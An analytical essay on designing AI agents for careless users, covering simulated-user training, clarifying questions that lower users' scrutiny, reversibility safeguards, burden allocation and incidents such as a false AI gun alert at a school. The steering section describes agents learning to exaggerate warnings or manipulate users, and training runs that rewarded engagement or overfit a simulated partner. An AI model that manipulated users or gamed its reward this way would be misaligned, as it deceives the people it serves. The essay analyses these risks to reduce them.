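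Training a model to write clearer solutions made it less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided nearly all of this loss by splitting the work between two models. The first solves the problem, and the second rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, keeping the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the second model loses reward for making it convincing. Accuracy was 56.9 per cent, compared with 57.0 for the solver alone and 22.3 for their version of the original method. The study had no human participants, so it isn't known whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

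Because of the 45-second limit, these are among the few training experiments with something like a hurried user. But the participants' only task was to look for mistakes, and they knew some solutions contained them, whereas a user who never checks gains nothing from text that is easy to check. The method also needs problems with known answers, which seriously limits its use for agents that write emails or plan trips.

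### Training with simulated users

Many harms build up over a whole conversation, so a reward for each single reply can miss them. CollabLLM, a method from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scores a reply by what tends to follow it:

reward(reply) = average of *R* over simulated continuations of the conversation

*R* combines success at the task, a penalty for length and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A simulated user, a program that plays the part of a person, produces the continuations by answering the model for a few more turns. A question that solves nothing by itself can thus earn a high reward if it leads to a better result later. This comes close to the realistic aim set out above, with the simulated user supplying *H*.

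In a test with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI's help, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. The simulated tests give some reason for caution, because training rewarded engagement directly and most of the gain was in engagement. On document writing, an AI judge gave one version an interactivity score of 92 out of 100, compared with 62 for the untrained model when it was told to ask questions. Similarity to the target document rose only from 35.0 to 36.8.

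The quality of the simulated user matters a great deal. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The most common kind of simulated user is a language model told to act like a person. The assistant trained with this kind won 50.6 per cent of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no improvement. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1 per cent.

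The first assistant's rewards had kept rising during training, so it had learned to work well only with its simulated partner. Giving the role-playing model personalities, such as an impatient one, helped on a benchmark but didn't close the gap, and neither did using a larger model.

Other comparisons suggest what is wrong with the role-players:

- *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably.
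- Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.
- *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of science news, reports that a language model asked to play a reader answered questions about the text far too accurately and never said it didn't know. Giving it a personality hardly helped, but adding an "I don't know" option did.

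Most of these errors make simulated users more like the ideal user, who reads everything and forgets nothing, so a developer can end up training for the ideal user without meaning to. With such users, the tidying agent would learn to ask, even if using the folder would cause real people far less trouble.

Simulators that learn from real messages are better, but chat logs record only what people typed, not whether they read the answer, looked away or lost money a week later. To simulate carelessness, developers would need data on it, such as how long people spend on approval requests and how many planted errors they miss. They could also check that simulated users approve bad requests about as often as real people do. Passing a test such as *UserProxyBench* (2026) wouldn't be enough, because it measures whether a simulated user follows its instructions, not whether it behaves like a person.

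### When a helpful question lowers people's guard

CollabLLM's gains came partly from asking users what they wanted. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) tested how such questions affect the people who answer them. Each of 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that somebody could install within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two of the three answers each participant received broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance, so the study trained no model.

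| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They were most easily misled about the subjects it had asked about, accepting 60 per cent of flawed answers when the flaw concerned one of those subjects and 43 per cent when it concerned something else. Somebody who had said they would install the lock themselves might see that the answer respected this and overlook the two-week delivery time.

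Assistants may still do better by asking questions, because the experiment kept the number of flawed answers the same in both groups, whereas real questions should improve answers. If an assistant gives flawed answers at rate *e* without asking questions, users accept flawed answers unchanged at a rate of 0.39*e*. When it asks questions, users accept 52 per cent of its flawed answers unchanged, so it has to bring its rate of flawed answers below 0.39/0.52 = 75 per cent of *e* to do better. Questions therefore have to prevent more than a quarter of flawed answers to reduce the number that users accept unchanged, and questions that only make people feel understood increase that number.

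The assistant could also repeat the fixed requirements next to its answer, so that the delivery date appears beside the one-week deadline. The study didn't test this, but its results show why user satisfaction, which CollabLLM's test with people measured, can't establish that users are safer.

### What developers' own rules ask for

AI companies also write guidelines for how their models should behave and use them in training. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* uses the term "side effects" for consequences that the people an agent works for might not expect or intend, such as money spent, messages sent or files deleted. Under the spec, the model should keep side effects small and confirm that they are acceptable, especially when they would be hard to reverse. It should also look for ways to make its actions reversible, such as by backing up a folder before changing it.

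Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. On long tasks, it suggests that Claude look for ways to avoid delays from waiting for a human, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It also accepts some reliance on Claude, provided the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

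Both documents therefore recommend confirmation and reversibility, the two options in the tidying example. If 30 per cent of users approved without reading, an agent that both asked first and used the recoverable folder would cost $2 + 30% × $2.50 = $2.75 a job. That is 25 cents more than using the folder alone, so asking first isn't worthwhile here. For an email, asking first is the only one of the two safeguards available.

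### Whether the training carries over

No developer can train an agent on every kind of mistake, so what it learns from some mistakes has to carry over to others. The training carried over to some extent with several of the methods above. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbot only on shopping, but its score on a test of factual questions rose from 0.41 to 0.52. Training on immediate ratings lowered the score to 0.38. The improvement on a test of flattery was tiny. Band and colleagues' model learned from trivia questions and also expressed its uncertainty well in biographies and biomedical answers, though those tests used a program in place of human readers.

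Research at Anthropic suggests that training a model to behave well in one situation sometimes improves its behaviour in others. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test raised the test score, but separate audits showed no matching improvement.

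Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less hopeful summary of the company's experience. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who found a few kinds of training that generalized and one that didn't.

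This suggests that an agent trained for careless users on thousands of tidying jobs with a recoverable folder could learn to use such folders without becoming any more careful with email. Training that explains why recoverable actions protect people who don't read the agent's requests might carry over to more tasks, but none of these experiments tried it. They also involved text and advice, not agents that delete files or spend money.

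A developer could test whether the training transfers to new kinds of human error by leaving some kinds out of it. For example, an agent trained only with users who approve requests without reading them could be tested with users who misunderstand what "clean up" covers, or who think they are still in a mode that makes no changes. At least a sample of the tasks would need real people, because a simulated user can make only the mistakes that its designers gave it or that appear in its data.

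## Who should bear the burden: agent, user or deployer

A developer who knows that many users approve deletions without reading them can train an agent to move deleted items to a recovery folder. That doesn't settle whether the developer should, because training and storage cost money and the extra step may slow the work. An agent can't bear these burdens itself, so they fall on its developer, and on its users through higher prices and slower work. The burden could instead be placed directly on users, or on the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it may do, who supervises it and how fast it runs.

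The argument for making the agent adapt has three premises:

1. Careless responses are foreseeable.
2. The agent or its maker can often prevent the resulting harm more cheaply than each user can.
3. Preventing the harm costs less than it saves.

The conclusion that the agent should adapt also depends on the premise that whoever can prevent a foreseeable harm with the least expense or effort should do so. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. Assigning the burden this way keeps total losses low, but it isn't always fair. The woman in Macau could easily have avoided the robot by staying at home that evening, yet she had a better claim to the walkway than a tutoring centre's promotional robot. The principle works better for a software company and its customers, who have chosen to deal with each other, than for bystanders.

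### Testing the premises

A developer with thousands of users can be sure that some will be careless, even if it can't predict which ones. Dutch nurses used workarounds in more than 60 per cent of drug administrations, and about a fifth of the software practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey approved requests by default. The form the carelessness takes is harder to predict. Boeing considered how pilots would respond to a fault in the 737 MAX, but its prediction was wrong. The first premise is therefore safest for companies that have watched people use the actual product while it fails.

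The second premise depends on how many users there are. Suppose a safeguard costs $500,000 to build, and careful checking would take each user $100 worth of time a year. With 100,000 users, the safeguard costs $5 per user, so it is cheaper than checking. With 1,000 users, it costs $500 per user, so checking would be cheaper in the first year. The two would cost the same in the first year if there were 5,000 users.

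Users also know things that the agent doesn't, such as which folder holds the only copies of the family photographs. Sharing the burden may then take the least effort, with the agent asking one question about irreplaceable files and backing up whatever the user names.

The third premise has to be checked for each safeguard separately. The average gain per job is

gain = *u* × *p* × *L* × *d* − *c*

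Here *u* is the share of users who are careless, *p* the chance that the agent makes a mistake, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, *d* the fraction of these losses that the safeguard prevents, and *c* the safeguard's cost per job. If 10 per cent of users are careless, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake, an uncaught mistake loses $1,000, and a safeguard costing 50 cents a job prevents 80 per cent of these losses, the gain is $0.80 − $0.50 = 30 cents a job. If only 5 per cent of users are careless, the same safeguard loses 10 cents a job.

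### Whether protection makes people careless

Safeguards can make people less careful. A user who knows that every deletion is recoverable has less reason to read the list of files, and by the checking rule would be right to stop reading it. This is called risk compensation, and the classic evidence for it comes from road safety. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety rules for American cars had saved no lives overall, because drivers took more risks and extra pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside the cars. In a later study of Munich taxis, cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cars without them, and their drivers took corners more sharply.

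Other safety measures have produced little or no risk compensation. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. Aviation falls in between. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, an article on who takes the blame when automated systems fail, Elish (2019) cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally declines as automation increases and that their skills fade. Elish also notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall.

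The objection is right about the direction of the effect in some cases, but the size also matters. In the example with 10 per cent careless users, mistakes cost an average of $1 a job without the safeguard and 20 cents with it. The share of careless users would have to rise to 50 per cent before losses returned to their old level, or to 25 per cent if we also count the 50 cents a job that the safeguard costs. A rise to 25 per cent is conceivable, so a developer should measure carelessness again after adding a safeguard.

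Anti-lock brakes may differ from seat belts in that drivers can feel the brakes working and use them to drive harder. A safeguard that people never notice gives them no reason to change their behaviour. But a recovery folder helps only users who know it exists, so it can't be entirely invisible. Someone who has learned to approve deletions without reading them, because one agent always keeps a copy, could also do the same with an agent that keeps none. A clear signal whenever an action is permanent would reduce this risk if agents used it consistently.

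### Slowing down people who know what they're doing

In the example, nine in ten users are careful, and each of them pays 50 cents a job for protection they don't need. They might also reasonably object on principle that an agent treats them as incompetent when it delays or second-guesses their decisions, such as an experienced programmer's request to delete a folder. Constant safeguards may even end up protecting nobody, including the careless users they were built for, because people turn them off when they get in the way. Nurses muted scanners and a Cursor user turned off deletion protection for this reason.

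The complaint about paternalism applies only to harm that users would do to themselves. A clerk who wants to skip a check on a customer's form is risking the customer's money, and the customer hasn't agreed to that. Even when only the user is at risk, a safeguard doesn't have to restrict what the user does. If a programmer deletes a folder, for example, keeping a copy for 30 days doesn't override that decision.

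Cost is the more serious part of the objection, and the best answer is to guard fewer actions. Suppose a tenth of the jobs account for nine-tenths of the losses, and the agent can recognise them. With 5 per cent careless users, guarding every job lost 10 cents per job. Guarding only the dangerous tenth prevents an average of 36 cents in losses per job and costs 5 cents, for a gain of 31 cents. It also leaves the programmer undisturbed most of the time. This doesn't help when the agent can't tell which jobs are dangerous, and somebody then has to decide whether to annoy careful users or leave careless ones unprotected.

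Letting people turn safeguards off is only a partial solution, since those who do so may include the users who most need them.

### From protecting users to steering them

To adapt to careless users, an agent needs a model of how people will respond to it. A model that predicts which wording will make people stop and read can also predict which wording will make them agree, buy or keep using the service. A company with such a model has a strong incentive to use it for sales, and outsiders would find this hard to notice. Even an agent trained only to reduce harm could manipulate people. If users ignore accurate warnings, exaggerated ones may prevent more harm, and the agent would then learn to exaggerate.

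Companies could exploit some user preferences that have nothing to do with how safe a system is. In *Who is responsible?*, a philosophical paper on robot errors and blame, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) cite research in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves for a mistake over robots that blamed the person or the team. An agent that apologises smoothly might therefore keep its users' goodwill without becoming any more reliable. Stedtler and Leventi also warn that designers who follow such preferences can reinforce stereotypes, since in one study men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but not female robots that did the same.

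The objection is much weaker against safeguards that change what happens than against those that change what people believe. A recovery folder, for example, protects users without influencing them at all. When an agent must influence beliefs, developers can train it to make them accurate, as Band and colleagues did by rewarding a model when readers made correct forecasts. A useful test is whether the method would still work if the user knew about it. Putting irreplaceable files at the top of a list passes, because the files are just as noticeable when the user knows why they are there, but inventing a danger fails. Users can't apply this test to a model's training, so somebody outside the company would have to.

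### What only the deployer can change

Some hazards are beyond the control of both the agent and its user. Workarounds in the Dutch hospitals were far more common when each nurse had six or more patients, and a scanner cannot fix understaffing. A company that connects an agent to both its live records and its backups creates a danger that changing how the agent behaves will not remove. Deployers also decide whether an agent works alone or step by step, which affects how it fails.

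They also decide the pace, which is part of a dispute over a US strike that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that the strike killed 123 children, and that Pentagon investigators found that outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed human analysts for missing changes visible in satellite images and public information about the school. They said that the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Palantir, which makes the targeting software, says that the software does not make lethal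 decisions and that humans remain responsible.

In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not formally released its findings. The Outlook India account appeared in September, six months after Albergotti's, so the people who blamed human analysts were not responding to it. The two accounts conflict on whether reliance on AI played a part, but in both the information was out of date. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes former officials on the war more generally. They say that the systems largely worked as programmed but that people may be unable to keep up with them. If they are right, the military could give reviewers more time, whatever software it uses.

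A software maker can't make its customers responsible for every harm that comes from how people read and react to its AI, because it decides which settings customers get and what the defaults are. A false alarm at a school in Maryland shows how closely the maker's choices and its customers' choices can be connected.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He had eaten a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. He told The Baltimore Banner that minutes later police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

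The school used Omnilert, an AI system that searches camera images for guns. The official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that people had already cancelled the AI alert, and that police came because of a separate human report. Some news reports suggested that officers responded to the alert itself.

| Time | What happened | Cheapest way to break the chain |
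|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sent out an alert | Hold back other notifications until the reviewers have decided |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police facilitator reviewed the alert and cancelled it | None needed, since the review worked |
| Before 7:17 | The principal opened the alert and missed the cancellation | Show "cancelled" on the image itself |
| 7:17 | The principal told the school's police officer, who called the local precinct | Ask whether the safety office had confirmed the alert |
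| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon | Tell the officers that the report came from an unconfirmed AI alert |

More accurate software would have prevented everything that followed, but that is probably the most expensive fix, and the cause of the error is disputed. The company blamed the lighting on the bag, whereas Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent had required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's report on the inspector general's findings. The district therefore relied on its reviewers to filter out the rest, and they filtered out this one within two minutes.

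The filter failed because the alert had also gone to people who weren't supposed to act on it. Five school employees and ten members of the police department received it. The district says notifications to other staff are only for awareness. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police who had cleared the grounds.

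Holding back the alert until the reviewers had decided would have delayed the principal's warning by up to two minutes, which could matter a great deal if somebody had a gun. Showing the current status on the image would have protected every principal in the district, however hurried, without delaying the warning, and its cost would probably have been small next to the district's $2.6 million contract. The maker would have had to provide the display, and the district would have had to make sure that everybody used it. The inspector general similarly recommended that all staff view alerts in the Omnilert app instead of relying on text messages, and that the district review how many people receive the alerts.

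The school's police officer could have asked one question, though the available accounts don't show what the principal said or whether the officer had seen the cancellation. The armed officers were in the worst position to correct the mistake. According to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, some of them doubted the alert, but they had to decide how to approach someone reported to be armed. They could have approached more calmly, at some risk to themselves if the report was true.

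The case passes the replacement test, since a principal who saw the cancellation would not have reported a gun. But that is a poor reason to put the burden on the principal. In-person training had supposedly taken place, but the inspector general couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. People also forget their training, so a status label that appears on every alert is more dependable.

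Allen had no control over any of this, and he bore most of the harm. His grandfather says that Allen is in therapy and avoids the benches where police detained him. The grandfather also suspects racial bias, because Allen is Black. The inspector general found none in the software, which analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called for help if the boys had been white. The finding about the software doesn't settle that, because a person's response can be biased even if the alert is neutral.

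### The moral crumple zone

After the incident, the company and the district said that the technology had worked as intended, and school officials said that the principal had made the report without knowing about the cancellation. The district promised reminders and retraining. Elish calls a person in the principal's position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

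One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water drained away, and workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made the accident much worse, but designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had run the plant for weeks with a pipe that kept clogging.

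Certification rules can build this pattern into a system. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, as on Air France 447, the autopilot is not at fault under the rules, so only the pilot can be blamed.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the impact, and the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been disabled. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some blame for not watching the road, but so did Uber, which had chosen to rely on a bored human as the last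 safeguard.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. Elish also points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to take the blame for a system's failure in the first days after a dramatic accident, before anyone has examined the design.

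### How people assign blame

Experiments support part of this account. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less. Human-response harms often involve errors by both the human and the machine, which is the situation in which a crumple zone would form.

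How much people blame a machine also depends on how independent it seems. Stedtler and Leventi describe an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed factors in the environment. When the researchers described the robot as autonomous, people blamed it almost as much as they blamed the human working with it. In another study they cite, people instead held partners more responsible when the partners seemed to have less agency. The studies used different tasks and measures, so it's unclear which result would apply to a household robot or a coding agent.

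Blaming the robot may shield the manufacturer just as well as blaming the human operator does, because a robot can't pay compensation or redesign itself. Participants in these experiments made quick judgements about short stories, while a court or an accident investigator can spend months on the evidence.

Hindsight makes those quick judgements harsher. Once people know how an event ended, they overestimate how predictable it was, which Stedtler and Leventi link to blaming victims. Readers of the Kenwood case know that the alert was false and that a cancellation had already reached the principal's phone. When deciding what to do, the principal had an enlarged picture of a teenager who might be holding a gun. To judge that decision fairly, an investigator could give other principals the same messages on the same kind of phone, without telling them the outcome, and count how many notice the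 cancellation.
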